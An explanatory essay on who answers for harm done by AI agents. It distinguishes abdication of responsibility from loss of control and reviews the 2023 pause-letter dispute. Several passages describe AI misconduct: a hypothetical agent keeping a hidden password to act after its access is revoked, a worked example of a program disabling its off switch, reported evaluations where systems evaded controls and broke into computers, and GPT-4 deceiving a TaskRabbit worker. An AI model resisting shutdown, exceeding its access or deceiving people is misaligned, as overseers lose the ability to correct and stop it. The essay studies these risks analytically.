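# Developers' responsibility for AI systems, loss of control, and the claim that AI is just a tool

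## What responsibility, control, tool and agent mean

Responsibility for an AI system concerns who must answer for the harm it does. This is hard to settle because several parties usually influence what the system does, and some systems now act for long stretches without anyone approving each step. A company that builds or runs an AI system abdicates responsibility when it refuses or fails to take on the duties to prevent, explain and repair harm from it. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, or have stopped trying to. Abdication and loss of control are easy to confuse because in both cases a machine does damage and nobody seems to be in charge. The words needed to distinguish them (responsible, control, tool, agent) each have more than one meaning.

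In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler supplies dialysis fluid to a regional hospital under a contract that earns it almost nothing. A manager at the wholesaler instructs an AI agent to cut the firm's costs by a tenth before the end of the quarter. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using software and accounts, without a person approving each step.) The agent ranks the firm's contracts by margin and, on a Friday evening, sends the hospital notice of cancellation. By Monday the hospital is short of fluid. Staff move patients to another hospital two hours away, and one patient becomes gravely ill on the way.

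Three parties made decisions that led to this outcome. The developer, which builds and trains the AI system, chose which behaviour to test before release and whether the agent would pause for confirmation before a step that is hard to undo. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to work and decides what it may access, here the wholesaler. It connected the agent to its contract software and let it cancel contracts without a second signature. The user is the person who gives the system its instructions, here the manager. The manager picked the target and the deadline and didn't mention hospitals.

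Other writers use these terms differently. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter of a Cambridge handbook on AI, describes "the user" as the most obvious culprit after an accident, but one of its two examples is a commander who decides to deploy an autonomous weapon. Under the definitions above, that commander is closer to a deployer.

### The senses of "responsible"

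Causal responsibility means having played a part in the events that led to an outcome, and it doesn't imply blame. The agent, the manager, the wholesaler and the developer all helped cause the shortage, and so, in a small way, did whoever drafted a contract that one side could end by email over a weekend. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a laboratory scientist who stumbles because a fly gets into her eye, breaks a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, yet few people would condemn her. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, meaning that she is a fitting target of blame. A person can be a fitting target without getting what they deserve, and some wrongs are too slight to punish.

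Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to others who can impose consequences. The wholesaler might owe an explanation to the hospital, to a regulator and to its own board. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, stop it or be punished for it, and it typically requires fault. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises the philosopher Joel Feinberg's three conditions for fault-based liability: the act caused the harm, the act was faulty because it made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm was of the sort that the fault made likely. Suppose the developer's only lapse in the hospital case was weak protection of customer data. That fault would not meet the third condition for the shortage of dialysis fluid, because the sort of harm it made likely was a data leak.

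The difference between accountability and liability, which people often treat as synonyms, affects what a company can get away with. Helen Nissenbaum, writing about computing in the 1990s, observed that establishing liability means finding someone to blame and to compensate the victim, after which nobody else has to answer for the harm. Accountability in her sense falls on everyone connected with the outcome, and its purpose is to make them build and run safer systems. The wholesaler could settle with the hospital within a week without anyone outside the firm ever learning what it had allowed the agent to do or what the developer had known. Sileno and Zurek (2023) use the terms differently in *Between Hammer and Terminator*, assigning responsibility to whoever determines that an action occurs, accountability to whoever justifies it, and liability to whoever takes the blame, legal or moral.

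All of this concerns responsibility after a harm. Responsibility can also mean a forward-looking duty to prevent harm, which comes with a role such as parent or teacher. Donald Gotterbarn, a writer on computing ethics, gave the example of a programmer assigned to write code that would raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole. The programmer solved the problem as given and never considered that a patient might be underneath. A technician later set the device to tabletop height while a patient was still there, and it crushed the patient. Gotterbarn argued that programmers ought to think about such contingencies even where no law requires it, and that a profession which understands responsibility only as blame after the event learns to make excuses.

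Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, two philosophers of technology, call this active responsibility. They argue that gaps in it arise when people are not aware enough of their obligations, not able enough to meet them, or not motivated enough to try. Only the last of these looks like refusal. The developer of the wholesaler's agent may have meant well but lacked a team that understood medical supply. That would still be a failure to take on the duty.

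A company can abdicate responsibility in only some of these senses. It can neglect to prevent harm, decline to explain it and avoid paying for it, but it cannot change whether it caused the harm or decide whether it deserves blame.

### Control and knowledge

Two conditions for moral responsibility go back to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, the action must originate in the person, without outside compulsion, and the person must be aware of what she is doing or bringing about. Philosophers now call these the control condition and the epistemic (or knowledge) condition. Some lists add a causal link as a separate condition. An autonomous system makes the control and epistemic conditions harder to meet, in different ways.

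The hospital case raises the question of control because no human chose to cancel the contract. When the notice went out, the manager was at dinner, and the developer's engineers had never heard of the wholesaler. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists among the new hazards of agents that they act directly on the world, so a failure can do harm before anyone can intervene. Some philosophers infer a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible although no one meets the conditions.

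The usual reply is that responsibility doesn't require control at the moment of harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car when it struck him, but she knew about her condition, weighed the risk and chose to drive, so most people would hold her responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven use the similar case of drunk drivers to explain what they call tracing, which means following an outcome back to an earlier human decision that put someone in a position to cause it. In the hospital case, tracing leads back to the wholesaler's decision to let the agent cancel contracts without a second signature, and before that to the developer's choice about confirmations.

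So the control that matters has moved from the people who use a system to the people who build it and set it up. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described the same shift in public offices that automated decisions on loans, benefits and fines. The official at the counter lost most of her discretion to the managers and computer experts who turned the rules into software. This can leave the person nearest to the harm with little control. If the manager who instructed the agent could not narrow its permissions, she controlled only the wording of that one instruction.

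The example of the epileptic driver is less conclusive than it seems, however. She is responsible because she knew the risk, so the example bases responsibility on knowledge rather than control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that there may be a responsibility gap where the consequences of using an AI system are truly unforeseeable.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have foreseen to be blamed for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) discusses a case in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. Some philosophers hold that John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that exactly that kind of event might follow. Others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. Many say the harm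 must have been reasonably foreseeable, meaning that John could reasonably have expected it, whether or not he did. The law similarly treats a harm as foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected that kind of harm.

Whether a harm caused by an AI agent was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. Nobody at the developer foresaw a shortage of dialysis fluid in one town. But anyone who thought about it briefly could have foreseen that an agent with a savings target and the power to cancel things would sometimes cancel something that somebody badly needed. Customers buy agents so that they don't have to spell out the steps, so if responsibility required foresight of the particular step, developers of more autonomous products would have a better excuse. The broad description seems better for a product whose maker sells it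 as able to find its own means, although almost any harm becomes foreseeable if one describes it vaguely enough.

What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. Batya Friedman discussed a programmer who released an early computer worm (code that copies itself from machine to machine) as an experiment and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. Because worms were new, she asked whether he had been negligent. A programmer today could not use that excuse. Similarly, a developer whose agents have already cancelled the wrong contract once could not call the same mistake unforeseeable the second time.

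Ignorance may itself be somebody's fault. John would seem much more blameworthy if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored a sign above the button. Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act" because it causes the ignorance from which the person later acts. A developer that never tested its agent on contract software has arguably done the same, and so has a deployer that never read the documentation. Most philosophers think culpable ignorance does not excuse what a person does, at least not fully.

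Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that if blame requires awareness, a person is blameworthy for the act that left them ignorant only if they knew at the time that it was wrong, or if their ignorance of that was also culpable. The same test then applies to that earlier ignorance, and so on back. On their view, people are blameworthy much less often than is commonly supposed, and a developer that sincerely never thought of testing might escape blame. It would still have failed in its forward-looking duty. The argument also wouldn't help it much in a negligence suit, where courts compare a developer's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

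Users have a different problem, because other people hold the knowledge they lack. In 2016 a civil society organisation examined risk scores that software had produced for 7,000 criminal defendants in the United States. Judges used such scores in sentencing and parole decisions without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. Kirsten Martin concludes that a company that sells a system for use in a particular setting takes on responsibility for its ethical implications there, because the company knows the design decisions and was the one able to make them. This reasoning fits the developer of a tool for courts better than the maker of a general-purpose agent, who sells into many settings and may know none of them well.

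### Tools, AI agents and moral agents

A tool is a thing whose effects we attribute to the people who make or use it. If a roofer drops a hammer on a passer-by, we blame the roofer rather than the hammer. People may call AI "just a tool" either to hold its maker responsible or to excuse the maker.

The natural contrast to a tool is an agent, but the word "agent" is ambiguous, which causes a lot of confusion. Computer scientists use it for systems that pursue goals. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of Bengio's review, defines AI agents as systems that carry out multi-step tasks towards a high-level goal "with little or no human oversight". That definition doesn't involve blame, whereas a moral agent is a being that can deserve blame or praise for what it does. "Autonomy" is ambiguous in the same way. In engineering it means working without a human in the loop,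 while in moral philosophy it means the ability to weigh reasons and act on one's own decision. The wholesaler's software was autonomous in the engineering sense all weekend.

"Agent" has a third meaning in agency law, where it refers to someone whom another person, the principal, authorises to act on their behalf. What the agent does within that authority binds the principal. An employee who signs for a delivery is an agent in this sense. The legal term implies that there is a principal behind the action, whereas in moral philosophy an agent is the one who acts.

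Philosophers disagree about whether an AI agent could also be a moral agent. Most deny that existing computers are moral agents in the sense of being able to bear moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing, last revised in 2023. One common argument is that blaming something makes sense only if it can feel the blame, and that a program cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Daniel Dennett, however, thought that a machine able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could be a moral agent, and gave the example of HAL 9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

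Sileno and Zurek look for a middle position between the two camps. They hold that a moral agent must control its actions, foresee their outcomes and evaluate them by some standard, and they think engineers can reproduce each of these abilities to an extent. Within evaluation, they usefully distinguish applying a standard from deciding what it should be. The wholesaler's agent could easily have applied a rule against cancelling medical contracts, but someone had to write that rule. In their scheme, that is the designer, who remains responsible for the policy.

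Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a more radical split, in which some artificial systems count as moral agents that are accountable but not responsible, much as people correct a dog without thinking it wicked. If a system behaves badly, the people who run it can modify or delete it, and nobody has to find a guilty human when blame is too hard to trace. Deborah Johnson objected that this separates the machine from the people whose intentions it carries and draws attention away from them. Her objection looks right in the hospital case. Deleting the agent would protect other customers, but it would not pay for the ambulances or explain why the agent could cancel a medical contract, and software can't owe anyone an explanation in the way a company can.

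A system can therefore be both an AI agent and a tool. "Agent" describes how the system works, while "tool" describes who its effects are attributed to. Showing that a system plans and acts on its own is not enough to show that its maker is any less responsible.

### Loss of control, active and passive

People have worried about machines escaping human control since the beginning of computer science, including Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 wording because that wording limits the term to catastrophic or existential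 risks, which call for a different kind of emergency response. But something can be irreversible without being catastrophic. The 2025 edition points out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

Under the 2026 definition, the hospital case is nowhere near a loss of control. One telephone call reinstates the contract, and the review distinguishes such unwanted behaviour from the scenarios it covers. Other definitions have a lower threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without specifying how long the loss must last or how severe it must be. If people cannot stop one agent for two days, they have lost control of it for two days,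 and it is useful to be able to say so without implying a catastrophe.

The 2025 edition gives the fuller account of the forms loss of control can take. In the active form, a system undermines human control, for instance by obscuring its actions or making itself hard to shut down. This may happen because the system is misaligned, meaning it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with the intentions of both its developers and its users. It may also happen because a person designed or instructed the system to resist interference, in which case there is an obvious person to blame even though control has been lost.

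Loss of control is passive when people stop exercising control. They hand important decisions to AI systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to supervise, or they trust the output too much to check it. Competition encourages this, since a firm that reviews every step may fall behind one that doesn't.

Research on automation bias (the tendency to misjudge how far one can rely on an automated system) gives some support to the idea of the passive form. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they assumed its sophisticated Aegis defence system had given its crew better information. They deferred to Aegis even though it did nothing to resist human control. Researchers have studied the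 passive form far less than the active one, and the 2026 edition mentions it only in a footnote to its chapter on loss of control.

### Two questions and four combinations

When an AI system causes harm, we can ask whether people kept control of it and whether those who built or ran it accepted responsibility. People kept control if someone could direct, correct and stop the system and was still trying to. Its developers or operators accepted responsibility if they took on the duties to prevent, explain and repair harm. Variants of the hospital case cover all four combinations of control and responsibility.

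| | Responsibility accepted | Responsibility refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Control kept** | The manager reads the agent's log on Saturday, stops the agent and restores the contract. The wholesaler pays for an emergency delivery and tells the hospital what went wrong. The developer adds a confirmation step. | The manager stops the agent just as fast. The wholesaler tells the hospital that the AI made a mistake, the developer points to its terms of use, and the hospital bears the cost. |
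| **Control lost** | The manager revokes the agent's access, but the agent has stored a second password and goes on cancelling contracts for two days. Both companies warn every customer, publish the logs and pay for the damage. | Nobody at the wholesaler has checked the agent's decisions for a year, and no one on the staff remembers how to manage contracts without it. The wholesaler replies to the hospital that the system handles such matters. The developer doesn't reply. |

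The loss of control is active in the lower left of the table and passive in the lower right, though either form could go with either response. All four stories are coherent, so the meaning of the two questions does not by itself let an answer to one settle the other. The answers could still be causally linked. For example, a wholesaler that never has to explain a cancellation has less reason to read the log, and after enough unread logs it may have no control left.

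The answers also come in degrees. A company may pay but refuse to explain, or explain at length but change nothing. If the developer accepts its part while the deployer denies having one, a single yes or no to the second question would hide who did what.

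## The 2023 dispute over the pause letter and the claim that AI is only a tool

In March 2023 two groups worried about AI argued in public about what to worry about. One group feared that humans would lose control of AI systems. The other thought this fear helped companies avoid answering for what their products were already doing.

### The letter and the reply

The dispute began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules,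 and outside experts would audit compliance. Other AI research could continue.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

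The pause letter asked whether society should automate away all the jobs, let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace people, or risk losing control of civilisation. But some of its complaints were about companies. It described the race between laboratories as out of control, objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and demanded new regulators and liability for harm that AI causes.

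Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on 31 March in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. Two years earlier they had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critical paper about large language models. The Future of Life Institute had cited that paper in the letter's first footnote as evidence that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence pose profound risks, and the four objected to the citation.

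They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but complained that the institute had buried these under talk of "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language makes people think a sentient being is behind the text, so people trust the output too readily and attribute agency to the wrong thing. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote.

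The DAIR statement also listed harms that companies were already causing, including worker exploitation, mass data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands. It attributed the letter's emphasis to longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is among the most important moral aims. Gebru and her co-authors denied that society had to adapt to a race between laboratories. They argued that the race consisted of decisions companies made for profit, which regulation could change. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and to answer for their systems' outputs, and they wanted the people AI affects most, such as migrants and gig workers, to have a say.

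The letter's critics overstated their case when they claimed that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it mentions both propaganda and liability. The Future of Life Institute replied the same day that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges". Still, much more of the letter is about what future machines might do to humanity than about harm that companies had already done.

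Both sides wanted watermarks and legal consequences for builders, and neither trusted technology executives to decide alone. They disagreed about whether to describe AI systems as things that might escape human control, and about whether that description gives the builders an excuse.

### The case for blaming the maker

Gebru and her co-authors put their argument about agency and accountability very briefly. Spelled out, it goes something like this:

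1. An AI system is an artefact, and what it does goes back to choices that people made when they designed, trained and released it.
2. An artefact is not a moral agent, so it cannot be accountable for anything.
3. When an artefact does harm, the people whose choices shaped it are accountable.
4. For AI systems, those people are mainly the companies that build and deploy them.
5. Therefore these companies are accountable for what their systems do.
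6. Describing an AI system as a powerful mind leads people to treat the system as the author of its actions.
7. People who treat the system as the author demand less of the company.
8. Therefore such descriptions help companies to escape accountability.

Most of this argument is older than the letter. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) made it about robots, by which she meant any artificial system that turns perception into action in the real world, including digital assistants. She argued that people design, make, own and operate robots, and that they determine the robots' goals either directly or indirectly, by deciding how the robots will learn. She therefore held that responsibility for a robot's actions should work as it does for any other tool, and that calling a robot a moral agent is a way of abandoning our own responsibility. By "slaves" she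 meant servants that people own. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, she said she regretted the title because people took her to mean that robots could be human and that we should treat them badly anyway.

Bryson also gave an example of how automation lets a company do less. A train fails to make its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. When a railway employs someone on the platform, passengers can expect whatever help a reasonable person could give. When it installs a machine instead, they get only what the machine can do, which depends on how much the railway chose to spend on it. Nobody in the example thinks the ticket machine has a mind, so companies can evidently shed responsibility without any talk of digital minds. This makes accounts that put most of the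 blame on such talk less convincing.

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents*, argued that computer systems are not moral agents, because moral agency requires mental states, in particular an intention to act, and computer systems have none. But she also denied that they are neutral. A designer gives a system a disposition to respond to inputs in certain ways, so its behaviour in use reflects the designer's intentions as well as the user's. Her argument therefore does not support a company that calls its product "just a tool" to suggest that it merely supplied an inert object.

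Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had taken the opposite side in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), arguing that artificial moral agents can be accountable without being responsible. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features an observer takes into account. The wholesaler's agent in the hospital case looks adaptable to a customer who sees only its emails, but an engineer with a complete description of the program might see only fixed rules. Floridi and Sanders do not require mental states at any level.

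Even if they are right, the companies would still be accountable, because a machine's share of accountability need not reduce anyone else's. When two people rob a bank together, neither one's sentence is halved because the other took part. The dispute about moral agency therefore matters less to whether the companies are accountable than both sides tend to assume. Bryson had a more practical worry, that a legal or public-relations framework would let people blame the robot. She compared this to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, when the chain of command had created the environment they worked in.

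### What the argument leaves open about control

Even if every step of the argument is correct, people may be unable to direct or stop an AI system. In 1935 officials in Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. Toads are not moral agents, and the officials were responsible for releasing them, but nobody has been able to get rid of the toads since.

Software that pursues goals can also escape control without having a mind. An essay in Undark (2026) cites formal research showing that agents pursuing objectives can have an incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose a program scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it can disable the switch without a penalty, its expected score is 1. A program that picks the plan with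 the highest expected score will disable the switch, even if it fears nothing and has no wish to survive.

This result depends on how engineers set up the objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, showed that a program uncertain about what its user wants can have a reason not to disable its off switch, because a sensible user who tries to turn it off is probably reacting to a bad plan.

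People can also lose control of an AI system for more mundane reasons. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* discusses a user named Yue, who asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest what it would archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent kept deleting her email despite her commands to stop. She had lost control of it for a while, whether or not OpenClaw is a moral agent.

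Bryson's claim that people determine a robot's goals has a weak point, because it covers two very different situations. An engineer who writes a rule knows what the rule is. An engineer who trains a model decides how it will learn, but has to test it to find out what it learned, and may miss something. Although both engineers are responsible for the result, the one who trained the model can't be confident that it has the goals she intended.

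The Future of Life Institute could have deleted every reference to minds and kept its main fear, which was that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control the systems that laboratories were building. So Gebru and her co-authors may be right that the wording misleads people, but the fear may still be justified. Defining "tool" can't settle whether it is, because that depends on what AI systems can do.

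In 2023 the evidence was thin. One of the Future of Life Institute's examples was that testers could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. There is more evidence now. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its systems had evaded technical controls during evaluations and compromised computers they were not supposed to reach. This makes it much harder to treat the fear as wholly imaginary, although breaking into some computers is still very different from replacing humanity.

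### Blaming the maker or the user

Calling AI a tool leaves open which people are to blame when it causes harm. Gebru and her co-authors concluded that companies must answer for what their systems produce. Bryson also considered AI a tool, but wrote that damage a tool causes is ordinarily its operator's fault, though the manufacturer may be at fault if the tool malfunctions because it was badly made. Developers have since relied on the first part of Bryson's rule to blame their customers, for instance over images that people made with the chatbot Grok.

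Bryson's rule works less well for AI agents than for hammers because it is often unclear whether an agent malfunctioned. If a hammer's head flies off in normal use, we blame the factory rather than the roofer. But when the wholesaler's agent cancelled the hospital's contract, no part of the agent was broken, and it found a saving, as the manager had asked. The developer can say that the product worked and the instruction was careless, while the manager can say that no competent product would have cancelled the contract.

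Tech Policy Press proposes a test that helps explain why this is so hard. If nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the instruction grants a licence rather than defining a task. By that standard, "cut costs by a tenth" is a licence, as are most things people ask of agents. The manager was careless to grant it, but the developer designed and sold a product whose main attraction is that it acts on such licences, so it seems odd for the developer to treat her instruction as misuse.

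The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, argues that AI is a tool built by people with clear, often corporate, interests. Companies leave this out when they call AI a tool to blame users. An AI company may well earn more when customers hand over more of their work and check less of it, whereas a hammer factory earns nothing extra when roofers become careless. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain in the law on liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

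### The proposal to build only tools

Some people who call AI a tool mean that developers should build it as one. Bryson asked which metaphor was accurate and, separately, which was appropriate, meaning what people should try to build and how they should sell it.

Other writers do not separate the claim that AI is a tool from the recommendation that it should be kept as one. Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, objects to a television interview in which Harari said that AI is an agent and not a tool. Her title makes a factual claim, but she also says that AI should remain firmly under human control, and she cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that AI systems should be developed as tools. This advice would be unnecessary if AI systems could never be anything else. Part of her disagreement with Harari also comes from their different definitions of an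 agent. She means something with forethought, intentions and the ability to reflect on itself, while he means something that can make decisions by itself.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, turned the distinction between tools and agents into an engineering proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). The Singularity Institute was a research organisation that feared an extremely capable AI pursuing the wrong goal. Karnofsky asked why anyone would need to build a system that pursued goals in the world. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he does. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which he can follow or ignore. An agent calculates which action would best serve a goal and performs it, whereas a tool does the same calculation and explains the result to a person, who decides what to do.

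The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. A system that waits for human approval is slower, and in a field like high-frequency trading it would be useless. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because a system that can choose what data to look at, what experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that only receives what its makers supply. A company that built only tools would therefore have a worse product than competitors that built agents, and would have a reason to start building agents too.

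A programmer can also easily turn a tool into an agent. A language model only produces text, but a short program can carry out that text as commands, feed the results back to the model and prompt it for the next step. On 30 March 2023, the day before the reply to the pause letter, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in this way without OpenAI having to change the model. A developer who promises to build only tools would therefore have to address what customers may connect those tools to.

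Several versions of the proposal have appeared despite these objections. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, who signed the pause letter, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without having goals of its own. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, by Seán Boddy and Joseph, treats agency as a matter of degree and proposes measuring and controlling it separately from intelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, urged companies to build powerful tools instead of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. His organisation had been accused of misattributing agency to AI, but he also recommends tools, because he thinks the alternative is possible and dangerous.

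If being a tool is a design choice, then a developer that releases an agent has chosen not to release a tool. This strengthens the case for holding developers responsible, since they can't say the system's independence just happened. Gwern's point about competition explains why they make that choice but doesn't excuse it. But anyone who argues this way also concedes that AI systems can be more than tools in Karnofsky's sense, and so that the question of control is real.

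### Three views of how the two risks are related

The dispute of 2023 left behind a broader disagreement about abdication of responsibility and loss of control. People have defended at least three views.

The DAIR statement argues that fear of losing control of AI distracts from developers' abdication of responsibility. It claims that talk of powerful minds shifts blame from companies to machines. It also claims that public attention is limited, so the time legislators spend on imaginary superintelligence leaves them less time to address data theft or working conditions.

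The claim about attention is plausible, but the best experimental evidence is against it, at least for the general public. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) report three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. That doesn't settle the matter, because reading headlines in a survey is limited exposure, and the experiments would miss any distraction in funding decisions or in parliaments, where legislators have little time.

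**Abdication is one form of loss of control.** Some accounts hold that people lose control of AI mainly by giving it away. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama writes in *Delegation and Destruction* that he used to dismiss existential risk because he couldn't see why people would be unable to hit the off switch. He changed his mind by thinking about organisations. Superiors have to delegate, partly because their subordinates know things they don't, and every delegation gives up some control. He expects people to delegate more and more authority to AI agents for the same reason. An NDTV Profit opinion column, *The Next Big Crisis Will Be Caused By An AI Agent*, adds that people can have the authority to intervene without being able to use it.

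Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) worked out the most detailed version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a selfish ruler has to keep many of them reasonably content. If AI systems take over these roles, people lose some of this influence. The losses reinforce each other. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who object. Humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power or disobeying an instruction.

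This is the passive form of loss of control on the largest scale. But it doesn't show that abdication is always a kind of loss of control. The wholesaler in the hospital case could stop its agent at once and still refuse to pay. People could also lose control through the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe without any particular firm abdicating. Each firm might test its systems, explain its mistakes and pay for the damage, and together they might still make human workers unnecessary. Abdication and loss of control overlap when somebody who has a duty to supervise a system stops doing it.

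Who is responsible for an AI system and whether it can be controlled are separate questions, but they affect each other. The Future of Life Institute makes a milder version of this point when it insists that the challenges don't exclude each other. Chesterman's article also separates the two questions. According to its introduction, the law can deal with many of the mistakes that AI agents make, and harder questions arise "when delegation becomes loss of control". When an operator loses control of an agent, it also becomes harder to say who should answer for what the agent does.

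Abdicating responsibility could also lead to loss of control. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* suggests that executives would soon put effective controls on their systems if they faced prosecution whenever an autonomous system they had created committed a cyberattack. A company that expects no consequences has less reason to spend money on containment. When a badly contained system then does something unexpected, the company excuses itself by saying it had no idea this would happen.

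That account is reasonable, though the columnist offers it as a suspicion. Prosecution might also have the opposite effect, because an executive who could go to prison over an incident has a strong reason to keep it secret, and other companies would then learn nothing from it. So even if the two problems feed each other, harsher penalties for one may not always reduce the other.

### A test of whether the risks are distinct

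To decide between these views, we can ask whether each risk can occur alone, whether their causes differ and whether their remedies differ.

The variants of the hospital case showed only that each risk can, in principle, occur without the other. The test requires real cases of companies that kept control but refused responsibility, and of companies that accepted responsibility but lost control. If no cases of either one of these kinds were found, the distinction would have little practical use.

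*Who May Command*, published by GARP, an association of risk managers, describes a dictatorship in which an AI system identifies dissenters and censors speech exactly as the ruler intends. The ruler may be proud of the results, but he refuses to prevent or repair the harm, so he has abdicated responsibility while keeping control. New York City's MyCity chatbot may be a more ordinary example. As Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* recounts, it told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Journalists and watchdogs struggled to establish who was legally responsible, because nobody at City Hall had written those answers. Loss of control was hardly the difficulty, since the chatbot was the city's own.

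Some attempts to classify AI systems blur this distinction. The same article describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard to treat AI systems roughly as medieval English law treated animals. They sort systems by how much risk they pose and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner is a Pomeranian and a dangerous one is a pit bull, while systems with no owner are foxes or wolves. But they also explain "domestication" as how responsive a model is to its user, which is a matter of control. A single scale for accountability and control has no obvious place for a system that doesn't respond to its known owner, or for one that responds to an owner nobody can identify.

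Differences in cause are harder to establish. A company may abdicate responsibility to save money, to protect its reputation, or because it never noticed that it had a duty. People may lose control because a system pursues the wrong goal, hides what it is doing or works too fast for anyone to follow. Although these causes look different, competition contributes to both risks, because it puts firms at a disadvantage if they spend money on victims or slow down to supervise. Shared causes wouldn't make the two risks identical, just as doctors treat lung cancer and heart disease differently even though smoking causes both.

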